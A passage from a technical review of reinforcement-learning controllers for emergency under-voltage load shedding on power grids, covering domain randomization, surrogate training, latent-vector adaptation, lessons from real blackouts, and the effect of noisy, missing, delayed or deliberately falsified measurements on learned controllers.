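Designers who don't know the real load parameters can train the controller on many possible sets of them, a method called domain randomization. Each training episode uses a new random set, for example with an air-conditioner share between 10 and 50% and a stall voltage between 0.45 and 0.70 per unit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward over all the sets.

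No simulator matches reality exactly, but if training covers a wide enough range of variations, the real grid should resemble one of them. The policy then can't exploit the peculiarities of a single simulated grid. The 2019 paper acknowledges that such "reality gaps" always exist and describes a plan to adapt methods that a co-author had used to transfer control of four-legged robots from simulation to hardware. The motor parameters stayed fixed during training in that study, but the 2021 study by Huang, Chen and colleagues varied load parameters as part of a method for adapting the controller.

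The main objection is that a single policy must compromise between grids that it cannot tell apart. Suppose that in half of the simulated grids the stalled motors soon restart by themselves, and in the other half they stay stalled. Voltage is 0.93 in both just after the fault. Shedding load costs 100 points and failing to restore the voltage costs 1,000. The average results are

- −50 for a controller that knows which grid it is in
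- −100 for one that always sheds
- −500 for one that never sheds

Without further information, the best policy is to shed every time, which is unnecessary in half of the cases.

A controller with memory can do better by waiting to see whether voltage rises. If the delay lowers the score by 30 points, the controller scores −30 when the motors restart and −130 when they don't, for an average of −80. This favors controllers that receive a history of measurements, such as the 2019 controller, which receives ten snapshots. But the controller can't wait long, because the usual voltage envelope requires voltage to reach 0.9 per unit within half a second.

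As with rare faults, the compromise depends on how often each type of grid appears in training. If the motors stayed stalled in only 5% of the simulated grids, a controller that could not wait would score best by never shedding load, and it would fail in all of those grids. When designers choose the range of grids and their probabilities, they are therefore deciding which failures to accept, even if they pick a uniform distribution.

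The load model has more than 130 parameters, so randomizing all of them widely would produce many unrealistic loads. Tenza and Ghiocel's results suggest which ones to randomize first. Besides the stall voltage, the stall time and the share of air conditioners, they recommend collecting data on the share of motors with under-voltage protection and on three thermal protection settings.

Like operating conditions, some of these parameters should vary together. Hot weather raises both air conditioners' share of the load and their stall voltage, so a designer could sample a temperature first and then choose load parameters to match.

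Randomization still cannot supply behavior that the model leaves out, such as air conditioners that stall only at the far end of a feeder.

### Training on a copy of the simulator

Covering many load settings takes many simulations. One way to make them cheaper is to train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator, and then train the policy mostly on the surrogate. Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for load shedding on a 300-bus network. Their surrogate predicts the change in voltages and remaining load over the next 0.1 seconds:

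sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, a is the controller's action and f is the surrogate network. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can build up. If the surrogate overestimates a voltage by 0.001 per step, the error could reach 0.04 after four seconds. The surrogate would then predict 0.97 when the true value is 0.93, and training would reward a policy that had failed to restore the voltage.

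Hossain and colleagues took several steps to limit this. They trained the surrogate to predict five consecutive steps accurately, feeding its own predictions back in. As the policy improved, it reached states missing from the original data, so they periodically ran it in the real simulator and retrained the surrogate on the results. They also softened the penalty for failed recovery near 0.95 per unit, because a hard threshold turns a tiny voltage error into a large error in reward. They made training more stable by starting with a policy that imitated a relay-based rule.

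Training with the surrogate took about 800 seconds and 15,000 simulator samples, compared with 6,500 seconds and 600,000 samples for a controller trained by PARS directly in the simulator. The two controllers performed almost equally well in tests with faults at 33 buses, 27 of them new. The average reward was −3,859.60 for the surrogate-trained controller and −3,828.91 for the simulator-trained one, a difference of 0.8%.

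This shows that the surrogate added little error of its own. Because both controllers were tested in the same simulator, the comparison cannot measure how far that simulator is from a real grid. The tests varied the faults and power flow cases but not the load parameters. Unlike the 2019 controller, the policy also received the fault's location, start time and duration as inputs, which might not be available in time in a real emergency.

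The shorter training time would be most valuable if designers used it to cover more types of load. The surrogate would then need examples of each type and some way to distinguish them, such as the load parameters or a longer history of measurements. Otherwise it would learn an average response that might not match any real load. For instance, if half the simulated loads recovered to 1.0 and half stayed at 0.9, the surrogate might predict 0.95 for all of them.

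### What planning models missed in real events

Real disturbances have repeatedly exposed errors in load models. After the western North American outage of August 10, 1996, a validation study showed that the models needed motors to reproduce the oscillations and voltage instability, according to NERC. In 2001, WECC introduced an interim model that treated 20% of the load as three-phase motors but included no single-phase air conditioners, and planners used it until 2014.

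That omission matters for FIDVR. NERC compares recordings of a fault in Southern California Edison's territory with two simulations. The older motor model did not reproduce the delayed recovery, while the composite load model reproduced it closely after engineers tuned its parameters. American Electric Power, a utility in several eastern and central states, also had to adjust the load shares and thermal protection settings to match its own events. These results show that the composite model can represent FIDVR, but not that engineers could have predicted the events, because they chose the parameters afterwards. Values that fit one hot afternoon may also not fit another.

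A load model that can represent stalling doesn't help if planners disable that feature. WECC first approved the composite load model with the stall time set to 9,999 seconds, so that no air conditioner would ever stall in a simulation. A project report on Idaho Power's grid, published by WECC (2024), describes the same workaround, with a stall time of 999, as the current way to remove FIDVR violations from studies, and calls it "a flawed approach". If a load-shedding controller were trained on such a model, its training would never include the emergency it is supposed to handle.

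Field recordings also show that the problem can be hard to detect from the transmission grid. In one event in Southern California, voltage on the 500-kilovolt grid recovered quickly, but voltage measured near customers took more than 15 seconds to recover and then overshot to almost 115% of nominal. A controller that measured only high-voltage buses could have classified the emergency as over.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, differed even more from the emergencies that load-shedding controllers train on. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected in a cascade, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, which describes the blackout as the first of its kind.

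ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation tripped near Granada. Another 727 megawatts tripped near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second later. Most of these plants were solar or wind. Each loss raised the voltage further, partly because it removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

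Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. The investigators recommend updating these defense plans to handle fast voltage changes.

Several assumptions a planner might reasonably have built into a simulation turned out to be wrong. Many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so a simulation that assumed the required settings could have shown plants staying connected when they actually tripped. Some conventional generators controlled voltage less effectively than required. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes the cause as "activation of inverter protection". Losing rooftop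 solar affects the transmission grid like a sudden increase in load.

The operating conditions were also unusual, with fewer voltage-controlling units scheduled that day than on any other day recorded in 2025, according to the research institute EPRI. EPRI adds that simulations used to plan for voltage problems work only if the models are accurate and engineers reassess them in time. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that in October 2025 investigators still could not explain two of the early trips, even with the recordings available.

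The reward function in the 2019 load-shedding study has no penalty for high voltage, so a policy trained with it is not trained to avoid overvoltages. Its only action, shedding load, would probably make an overvoltage worse. Connecting more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, would have been more useful in Spain. Operators switched these by hand, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. A controller could switch reactors much faster, but only if its designers had included both the reactors and this type of event in training; widening the range of air-conditioner parameters would not have helped.

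### Testing outside the simulator

The main load-shedding results come from simulations. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their 2019 controller offline, Hossain and colleagues tested theirs in a simulator, and the Texas grid is synthetic. None of these studies reports a test on recordings of a real disturbance or on physical equipment, so they do not directly measure the gap between simulator and grid.

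Designers could feed voltages that utilities have already recorded during past events into a controller and check its decisions. This would work well for faults from which the grid recovered by itself, where the right decision is usually to do nothing. It works less well when the controller would have shed load, because the recording doesn't show how the voltages would have changed after the first 20% cut. To test a full sequence of actions, engineers would have to fit a load model to the event and run the controller in simulation again, preferably with several load models that match the recording about equally well.

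Engineers can test hardware by connecting a physical controller to a real-time simulator, which reveals problems with communication delays, computing time and switching equipment. But the air conditioners would still be simulated, so any error in their stall voltage would remain. A controller could also run on live measurements in a control center with its outputs disconnected. That would expose it to real loads without risk to customers, but serious faults are rare, so it might take years to collect enough of them to judge its decisions.

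## Can a controller be adapted to new conditions before a fault occurs?

Domain randomization produces a single policy for every grid the designers can imagine, so the policy's performance on any one grid is a compromise. An hour before a fault, operators know much more than the designers did. They know which plants are running, and they have short-term load forecasts, whose error Huang and colleagues put at 1 to 2%. Adjusting the controller to the forecast could remove much of the compromise if it can be done quickly enough.

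### A policy with an adjustable setting

Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier grid controllers rely on generalization that their training does not guarantee. How well they generalize depends on how closely a new grid resembles the training grids, and operating conditions can change greatly within a few hours. The tests on new faults and load levels show that the controllers often do generalize, so the argument is strongest for grids that differ a lot from the training grids.

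Their alternative gives the policy an extra input, a short list of numbers called a latent vector. The numbers have no preassigned meaning, but changing them changes the policy's behavior while its weights stay the same. For example, one vector might lead to early load shedding and another to waiting. Before operation, a search program looks for the vector that works best in simulations of the forecast grid. Searching over a few numbers is much faster than retraining tens of thousands of weights.

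The method comes from robotics. In *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization* (2019), Yu, Tan and colleagues trained a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation, then searched for the best vector on the real robot in 15 trials of up to five seconds each. The simulated robot had walked only on flat ground, but after the search the real one climbed a slope of about 10 degrees. A policy trained by domain randomization fell backward on the same slope. Tan and Yu also worked on the later grid study.

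This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to perform well after it is adapted. The method Yamashita and Yu used for new topologies also does this, but it adapts the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues avoided that approach because it usually changes the weights in small steps, and a very different grid might require many steps.

### Fitting the vector and the weights

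Ideally, training would find the weights

θ* = arg max_θ Σ p_E max_c J_E(c, θ)

where p_E is the probability of drawing grid E in training, and J_E(c, θ) is the expected total reward on that grid with vector c and weights θ. Solving this directly is expensive, because every candidate set of weights needs its own search for the best vector on each grid. The algorithm therefore alternates between two easier problems:

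c_E ← arg max_c J_E(c, θ), with the weights fixed

θ ← arg max_θ Σ p_E J_E(c_E, θ), with the vectors fixed

Training in the 300-bus study took 25 rounds. In each round, the program drew three grids and 12 contingencies, searched for a good vector for each grid, and then updated the weights 20 times on the 36 combinations of grid and contingency.

Bayesian optimization searches for the vector. It fits the same kind of statistical model as Kriging to the vectors already tried, then uses the model to estimate the reward μ(c) and its uncertainty σ(c) for any other vector. It next tries the vector with the highest value of μ(c) + κσ(c), where κ controls how much the search favors unexplored vectors. Suppose κ is 2, one vector has a predicted reward of −1,200 with an uncertainty of 50, and another has −1,500 with an uncertainty of 400. Their values are −1,100 and −700, so the search tries the second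 vector, even though its predicted reward is lower.

PARS updates the weights. It draws N random directions δᵢ in the space of weights and simulates the policy after a small step forward and a small step backward along each one. It keeps the b directions with the best results and computes

θ ← θ + (α / (b σ_b)) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻) δᵢ

Here rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the average rewards after the forward and backward steps, σ_b is the standard deviation of the rewards for the chosen directions, and α is the step size. Each update moves the weights toward directions that raised the reward and away from those that lowered it. With 128 directions and 36 scenarios, one update takes 128 × 2 × 36 = 9,216 simulations, and the 500 updates take about 4.6 million.

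The vector searches need only about 29,000 simulations in total, yet training took 11.6 hours, compared with 9.5 hours for PARS alone. This is probably because Bayesian optimization must finish one trial before choosing the next, which leaves most processors idle.

Huang and colleagues fit this procedure into the normal grid operating schedule. Training happens a day ahead on a range of forecast conditions, and operators can reuse the policy on later days if conditions are similar. Between an hour and five minutes before operation, the program repeats only the vector search, using the latest forecast. The weights and the vector stay fixed during a fault.

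Adaptation works better when training uses the same search. When Yu and colleagues allowed 25 trials per search during training, their simulated robot later earned an average return of 1.95 on conditions outside the training range. When they allowed only one trial, which amounts to picking a vector at random, it earned 1.51. Even after adapting, the better version earned less outside the training range than within it, where its return was 2.95.

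### The 300-bus experiment

| | Training | Adaptation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow cases | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Load when scaled across the whole system | 100–135% | 90–140% | 92.4–142.1% |
| Load in the zone with load shedding | 100–150% | 82.8–159.7% | 85.3–162.6% |
| Air conditioners' share of load | 44% | 35, 44 or 55% | As in adaptation |
| Stall voltage (per unit) | 0.45 | 0.45–0.53 | As in adaptation |
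| Stall time (seconds) | 0.032 | 0.05–0.1 | As in adaptation |
| Contingencies | 18 | 102 | 40 |
| Fault duration (seconds) | 0.05 or 0.08 | 0.06, 0.1 or 0.18 | 0.05–0.2, random |

The 18 training contingencies combined nine fault buses with two fault durations, and the 102 adaptation contingencies combined 34 buses with three durations. Nine power flow cases and four sets of motor parameters gave 36 target grids. The program found a separate vector for each grid, which took 14.1 minutes on 1,152 processor cores. (Huang gives 5.3 minutes in his 2023 slides.) Each adapted policy was tested on 40 faults, for a total of 1,440 tests.

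Huang and colleagues describe some of the target grids as outliers, but all 36 were outliers in one respect, because training used a single set of motor parameters that none of them shared. The vectors could therefore only have learned to represent differences in load and generation. They still helped, possibly because a grid with more air conditioners needs much the same response as a more heavily loaded one, namely earlier or larger load shedding.

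In 94.69% of the tests, the adapted policy earned more reward than a policy trained by PARS without a vector. In 88 tests, only the adapted policy restored the voltage to the required standard.

The study describes one test in detail, a 0.15-second short circuit at bus 26. The PARS policy received a reward of −25,833, the adapted policy −2,715 and MPC −2,742. Under the PARS policy, voltage at 11 buses did not recover. The adapted policy restored voltage at every bus while shedding less load than the PARS policy and the same amount as MPC. Bus 26 was one of the nine training buses, but the fault lasted almost twice as long as any in training. The study gives MPC's reward only for this test, which is thin support for its conclusion that the adapted policies perform comparably to MPC.

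There is little public evidence about adaptation on larger grids. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023) is the final report of the project behind this research and the Texas study. It lists the method among those tested on a model of a real grid with about 20,000 buses and states that the tests met the project's targets, but it gives no separate results for adaptation. Huang's slides present one example from the grid of PacifiCorp, a western US utility, where the learned controller tripped one generator producing 300 megawatts and conventional protection would have tripped eight, with a total of 1,000 megawatts. The slides do not show whether adaptation contributed to this result.

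### Missing comparisons

Huang and colleagues do not report how many times the PARS policy restored the voltage and the adapted policy failed. Based on the win rate, the PARS policy did at least as well as the adapted policy in about 76 tests. Failure carries such a large penalty that these almost certainly include every test that only the adapted policy failed. Adaptation therefore increased the number of successful recoveries by between 12 and 88, or 1 to 6% of the tests. The study also doesn't report how many tests both policies failed, so neither policy's recovery rate is known.

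Huang and colleagues conclude from the 88 failures that ordinary learned controllers cannot be assumed to generalize. But the PARS policy and the adapted policy had both trained on only one set of motor parameters, and the adapted policy then received a vector tuned on 102 simulated faults with the target grid's own motors. A PARS policy trained on many sets of motor parameters would have been a fairer comparison. Testing the adapted policy with its vector left at the starting value of zero would also have shown how much of the gain came from the tuning.

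In the robot study, even the version that picked its training vectors at random clearly outperformed domain randomization. Yu and colleagues think this may be because such training resembles training several ordinary policies, from which the search then picks the best. If so, grid designers might get part of the gain without a latent vector by training a handful of PARS policies, simulating each on the forecast grid, and choosing the best.

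### How accurate the forecast must be

The test loads differed from the loads used in adaptation by 2.1 to 2.9% of the base-case load, so the results show that the method tolerates small errors in the load forecast. The air conditioners' share of the load, their stall voltage and their stall time were the same in adaptation and testing. In practice, operators know these three values only roughly, and small changes in them can determine whether a fault requires any load shedding.

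A vector tuned for the wrong motors could be worse than an untuned one. If the forecast share of air conditioners is 35% but the real share is 55%, the search may select a vector that makes the controller shed too little load. This could have been tested by running each of the 36 existing vectors on the same power flow case with the other three sets of motor parameters. That would take 36 × 3 × 40 = 4,320 simulations, fewer than half as many as a single weight update in training.

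Designers could also tune the vector on several plausible sets of motor parameters and choose the vector with the best average performance across them. This involves some of the same compromise as domain randomization, but over a much narrower range of grids. It might take little extra time, because each trial in the search simulates 102 faults, and 1,152 cores could in principle simulate those faults under 11 sets of parameters at once.

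### Errors in the simulator

Yu and colleagues ran their search on the real robot, so the vector could compensate for errors in the simulator. Grid operators cannot cause 102 short circuits to test a controller, so their search has to run in a simulator. This study used the same simulator to train the policy and to run the search, so any behavior missing from it is missing from both stages. Adaptation can correct for a heat wave that operators know about, but not for a persistent error in the simulator's motor model.

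In some slower energy problems, a controller can be trained on the real system. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a policy first in simulation and then in the actual environment, to close the gap between the two. A poor decision in scheduling a battery usually costs a little money, whereas an emergency controller trained this way would have to learn from real blackouts.

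### Changes during a cascade

Yu and colleagues note that their method assumes conditions do not change significantly over time. A robot that walks from a slippery surface onto a rough one would need a new vector. A grid in a cascading failure has the same problem, since each line that trips makes the forecast used for adaptation more out of date. The cascade that caused the 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States and Mexico took 11 minutes, less than the 14.1 minutes that one adaptation takes. Even if adaptation took 5.3 minutes, the new vector would be ready only when such a cascade was nearly half over.

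The adapted policy still reacts to new voltages during a cascade. It also uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier measurements, so it may detect some of the changes by itself. But when the grid has just lost several lines, the policy again depends on the kind of generalization that Huang and colleagues consider unwarranted.

Operators could prepare vectors in advance for likely outages. Preparing vectors for 100 outages, at 14.1 minutes each, would occupy the cluster for 23.5 hours, which is too slow for an hourly forecast. Operators would also need to identify the outage within seconds to select the right vector.

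Another approach trains a second neural network to estimate the vector from recent measurements. This network is fast enough to use during an event, but its estimates can be poor when the grid differs notably from the training grids. Huang and colleagues therefore chose the slower search, which gives a more reliable vector.

### Meta-learning in slower energy problems

More recent research applies meta-learning to problems that leave minutes or hours for each decision. In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) trained a policy to restore power to critical customers after a storm, using local generators and batteries. It makes a decision every five minutes for six hours. After training on each task, the algorithm moves its starting weights toward the weights that worked for that task:

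φₘ₊₁ = φₘ + (1/m)(φ̂ₘ − φₘ)

Here φₘ are the starting weights for task m and φ̂ₘ are the weights after training on it. The factor 1/m makes the result a running average of the solutions found so far. For an unseen task, the policy needed 2 to 4 episodes of fine-tuning, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary training. Over 15 scenarios on a 13-bus network, the policy restored 96% of the load on average, while MPC restored 82%.

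Abdeen and colleagues also measured the effect of forecast errors on a version of their controller without meta-learning. As the error in the renewable generation forecast rose from 0 to 25%, the reward of a controller with a two-hour forecast fell by 12%, while MPC's fell by 36%. They trained a separate controller for each level of error, so each had learned how much to rely on its forecast. Designers of emergency controllers could similarly add errors to the load and motor parameters during adaptation. The percentages do not carry over to emergency control, because the simulations omit the grid's transient behavior in the seconds after a fault and keep the network fixed throughout restoration.

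Meta-learning can also make adaptation worse. Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026), in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, trained controllers for batteries in buildings. On an unseen task, their method reached a given level of reward after about 70,000 simulated steps, compared with 400,000 when starting from random weights. The advantage shrank as the new buildings differed more from the training buildings, and for the two least similar groups the meta-trained controller did worse than one that started from random weights. In the restoration study, the meta-trained policy started worse than an ordinary one on one of the six test tasks listed, although the text describes an improvement on all of them.

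The latent-vector method is more limited because it doesn't change the policy's weights. If the policy never learned a suitable response, no vector can produce it. For example, adjusting the vector could not enable a policy trained only to shed load to handle an overvoltage like the one in Spain. Before using an adapted policy, operators could at least compare it with the unadapted one in simulation and keep the better one.

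### Retraining close to real time

A simpler option is to retrain all the weights on the latest forecast. Huang and colleagues introduced PARS in 2020 partly to move training from days ahead to hours ahead of operation. They also suggested updating control schemes during hurricanes and cascading outages. PARS runs many simulations in parallel. Going from 3 cores to 1,152 made training on the 300-bus network 136 times faster, cutting it from about 40 days to less than 10 hours.

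That is still about 40 times as long as one adaptation. For a controller to be ready for a peak at 5 p.m., training would have to start at about 7:30 a.m., using the forecast available then. With the adaptation study's settings, each weight update requires 9,216 separate simulations, so 9,216 cores could cut training from 9.5 hours to a little over one hour if speed kept rising in proportion to the number of cores. To go faster, designers would have to split individual simulations among several cores. Retraining within an hour would be much harder on the synthetic Texas grid, where training took 110 hours.

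Unlike adaptation, retraining can teach the policy new responses, for example to a type of contingency that became likely only that morning. But it relies on the same forecast and simulator as adaptation, so it doesn't correct errors in the motor model. It also leaves less time for checking. Adaptation takes about 15 minutes, so if it starts an hour ahead, operators have about 45 minutes to test the result on other simulated faults.

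A compromise would be to fine-tune the previous day's weights. At the speed of the original training, 14.1 minutes would allow about 12 updates instead of 500. The 2021 study did not compare this with tuning the vector, although both would use the same time and forecast. The restoration study tested a policy that started each task with the final weights from the previous task. It restored 68% of the load, compared with 96% for the meta-trained policy, which suggests that the previous day's weights may be a poor starting point if conditions have changed a lot.

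## How do wrong measurements, accidental or deliberate, mislead the controller?

Adaptation and retraining prepare a policy for the grid that operators expect, but neither helps if the controller receives wrong measurements. The controller responds to a false reading of 0.96 per unit as it would to a true one. Sensors drift, messages arrive late or not at all, and an intruder in the communication network may deliberately change the readings.

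### Noise and bias

Huang and colleagues tested their 2019 controllers by adding random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to each measurement, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. For load shedding, they report the effect in one scenario, the 0.1-second fault at bus 3 with 120% load, where the noise did not affect the controller's decisions or performance. For the braking resistor, the learned controller beat the older table-based method in every noisy test, but that comparison doesn't show how much the noise reduced either method's reward.

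Independent errors with a mean of zero are the mildest kind, because they partly cancel out. If the load-shedding controller's ten successive readings of a voltage have independent 1% errors, their average has an error of 1%/√10, or about 0.3%. A constant bias of 1% is the same in all ten readings, so the average is still off by 1%, which is about 0.01 per unit near the 0.95 threshold.

Suppose a voltage has settled at 0.945, just below the acceptable level of 0.95. With 1% noise, a single reading is above 0.95 about 30% of the time, and the average of ten readings about 5% of the time. A sensor that reads 1% too high gives 0.954 every time, so the controller could stop shedding load before the voltage has recovered and incur the large penalty for failure. A sensor that reads 1% too low turns an acceptable 0.955 into 0.945, and the controller may disconnect customers unnecessarily.

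Noise does more harm than bias when a policy responds to the trend in voltage. The difference between the newest and oldest readings has a noise error of about 1.4%, while a constant bias almost cancels out. A network can learn to balance these effects, but only if its training includes measurement errors. Huang and colleagues describe adding noise to the trained network's inputs, so training probably did not reward averaging the readings.

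*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction between errors that cancel and errors that persist, though on a slower problem. Its controller was trained to limit solar output, car charging and heat pumps on a model of a real German grid. The controller has minutes to act and receives measurements from only 10% of the buses. It reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9% with exact measurements and by 98.8% with zero-mean noise based on the sensor manufacturer's specifications.

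Errors in the grid model did much more damage. When Hoppe and colleagues trained the controller on a grid whose line parameters were typically off by 5%, the reduction fell to 79.6%. Its detection stage missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%, compared with 1.2% under noise. The parameter errors were random, but they stayed fixed throughout training and together made the lowest voltages look higher than they were. The controller therefore learned to intervene too little, much as it would with a biased sensor.

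Direct tests of learned load shedding with a biased sensor are hard to find. The closest test is of automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants over seconds to minutes to keep frequency at its nominal value. *DRL2FC* (2024) tests a learned controller designed to resist falsified data on a two-area grid model. In one test, a frequency sensor had a constant error of 0.01 per unit, or 0.6 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. The learned controller restored the frequency to its nominal value, while three conventional controllers, including MPC, failed to keep it there. A learned controller designed to handle a constant sensor error can thus cope with one, but the ordinary load-shedding controllers were not designed to do so.

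### Missing and late readings

Wide-area controllers depend on phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that take precisely time-stamped readings of voltage and current many times a second. According to *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning for Missing PMU Data* (2025), power systems typically lose 10 to 30% of PMU data. Even a 10% loss would be a problem for the 2019 controller, whose input is ten snapshots of 11 measurements each. If each measurement were lost independently, only 31% of snapshots would be complete, and all ten would be complete about once in 100,000 steps.

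The software therefore has to substitute a number for each lost reading. If it enters zero, the input looks like a total voltage collapse, and the controller sheds too much load. If it repeats the last value received, and the sensor failed just before the fault, the input shows normal voltage throughout the emergency, and the controller sheds too little. A network trained only on complete data has not learned to handle either case.

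A better substitute is calculated from the readings of sensors that still work. *An Online Data-Driven Method for Microgrid Secondary Voltage and Frequency Control* (2022) tested this on a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. Its controller learns a model from data but does not use reinforcement learning. When the PMU at one generator failed, the method replaced its readings with a randomly weighted average of those from neighboring buses, and still brought voltage and frequency back to normal. According to the paper, performance can suffer if many PMUs at sensitive points are missing.

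Sensors often fail together, for example when a storm damages a communication tower. The 2025 study of missing data simulates this on a 145-bus network. It removes 30% of the readings at random and also imposes gaps of 300 consecutive time steps at more than half of the buses with PMUs, which brings the overall loss to 60%. If each time step were 1/60 of a second, a gap would last five seconds. A load-shedding controller has to restore voltage within four seconds, so it could go through an entire emergency without data from those buses.

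Late readings cause a different error, which grows with how fast the voltage is changing and is zero when the voltage is steady. Suppose voltage is recovering at 0.3 per unit per second and a reading arrives 0.3 seconds late. The controller receives 0.86 per unit when the true voltage is already 0.95, and may shed load unnecessarily.

*Wide Area Measurement System-based Low Frequency Oscillation Damping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a learned controller that damps slow power swings between regions. The tests used delays typical of different communication channels, including 150 to 300 milliseconds for signals sent over power lines. The learned controller outperformed a conventional controller and a predictive method designed for delays, and it still contained the oscillations with the delay of a satellite link.

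A wrong timestamp is harder to handle than a known delay, because the controller combines readings from different moments as if they were simultaneous. If one bus's voltage reading is from before the fault and the others are from after it, together they form a pattern that the grid never produced and that training probably never included. A uniform delay, by contrast, is easy to add to the simulator. So are biased sensors and gaps in the data, since simulating them requires no knowledge of the customers' motors. Designers could draw a new bias for each sensor at the start of every training episode and remove some sensors at random.

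### Why a small, well-chosen error does more harm than noise

False data injection is the deliberate falsification of the measurements that a controller receives. It can do much more damage than random noise of the same size, as a policy with three inputs shows. Let the policy order the shedding of 20% of the load at a bus. Near the present readings, each error of +0.01 per unit changes the order as follows:

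- newest voltage at the bus: 8 percentage points less shedding
- older voltage at the bus: 5 points more, because the voltage appears to be falling
- voltage at a neighboring bus: 2 points less

If each reading is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects usually partly offset one another. The eight combinations of signs raise or lower the shedding order by 1, 5, 11 or 15 points, or 8 on average. Only one of the eight lowers it by the full 15 points, from 20% to 5%. Someone who knows the policy can choose that combination every time and so push the order the same way at every step. Random errors change direction from step to step, so they partly cancel over an emergency.

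The difference between the effects of deliberate and random errors grows with the number of inputs. If n inputs have equal influence, the combined effect of deliberate errors grows in proportion to n, while that of random errors typically grows only with √n. The ratio of the two would be about 10 for the 110 inputs of the 2019 controller and about 27 for the 726 measurements of the Texas controller. Inputs to real networks do not all have equal influence, so these ratios are upper limits for a linear policy.

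A neural network is not linear, but for small changes it behaves almost as if it were. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, use the approximation

Δa ≈ J δ

where δ is the error in the inputs, Δa is the resulting change in the controller's action, and J is the matrix of sensitivities of each output to each input. Ordinary training rewards good control on true measurements and does nothing to keep the entries of J small. They can therefore be large, in which case the network amplifies small errors.

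### Falsified measurements in load shedding

Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) studied this threat for under-voltage load shedding in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*. They used the same platform and 39-bus network as the 2019 study and trained controllers with that study's algorithm, deep Q-networks (DQN), as well as with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). The controllers' inputs were recent voltages at four buses and the remaining load at three.

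In the main experiment, the attacker knows all the weights of the SAC controller and can alter its inputs at every step. Wan and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing the false data. Five were general methods from research on neural networks, and five were designed to make the controller shed no load. The average change to the inputs, as measured in the study, was 0.06 for all ten.

With true data, the controller's average reward was −2,301, and voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. The general methods lowered the reward to between −5,719 and −9,539, but voltage was still below the curve only 0.9% of the time, so most of the lost reward probably came from unnecessary load shedding. The methods aimed at preventing load shedding lowered the reward to between −17,202 and −27,158, and voltage was below the curve 27 to 39% of the time. Both kinds of method changed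 the measurements by the same amount, so the difference came from the direction of the change.

The attacker does not need to know the exact controller. Wan and colleagues also gave the DQN and PPO controllers false data designed for the SAC controller. On average, the reward became about 8.5 times worse for DQN and 3.7 times worse for PPO, and the time below the recovery curve rose by 27 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Keeping a controller's weights secret therefore offers only limited protection if someone can train a similar controller. That is fairly easy on a public test network but much harder for a utility's own grid.

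These results probably overstate the danger from small errors. If 0.06 is an average per input, it corresponds to 6% of nominal voltage, several times the 1% noise in the 2019 test, and a utility might notice errors that large. The main results also don't include random noise of the same size, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from choosing the errors deliberately and how much from their larger size. The attacker can also change older readings in the input as well as the newest. An attacker could do less against a controller that stored its past readings securely, because those readings could not change after they arrived.

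### Evidence from other grid tasks

Research on slower tasks provides the missing comparison with random noise. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, changed the inputs of voltage-regulation controllers by up to 5%. Their attacker does not know the controller's weights but can submit inputs and record its responses. Two controllers were learned, one with PPO and one with a related algorithm, A2C, and the third used MPC. The average rewards over 200 tests on a 39-bus network were:

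| Controller | True data | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

Random errors made little difference compared with the variation between tests, and the PPO controller scored better with them. Deliberately chosen errors more than quintupled the penalties of both the PPO and A2C controllers and raised MPC's by 73%. Chen and colleagues point out that chosen errors also represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error, so the result matters even to a utility that does not expect an attack. But these controllers adjust power injections in a grid in steady state, so the results don't directly show how measurement errors affect stability in the seconds after a fault.

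In the 2019 load-shedding tests, wrong motor parameters appeared to hurt MPC more than the learned controller. In Chen and colleagues' tests, wrong measurements hurt the learned controllers more, so which type is more robust may depend on what is wrong. It also depends on each controller's design. Shereen, Kazari and Dán's *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* reports that false data did less damage to learned voltage controllers than to model-based ones in a simulated microgrid with four generators, the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result. Finding false data that would harm the learned controllers also took more effort.

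One possible explanation is the information each controller uses. In that microgrid, each learned controller uses only its own generator's voltage and frequency, while the model-based controllers also use measurements from neighboring generators. A false reading at one generator can therefore directly affect several model-based controllers but only one learned controller. Central load-shedding controllers combine measurements from the whole region, so they lack this protection.

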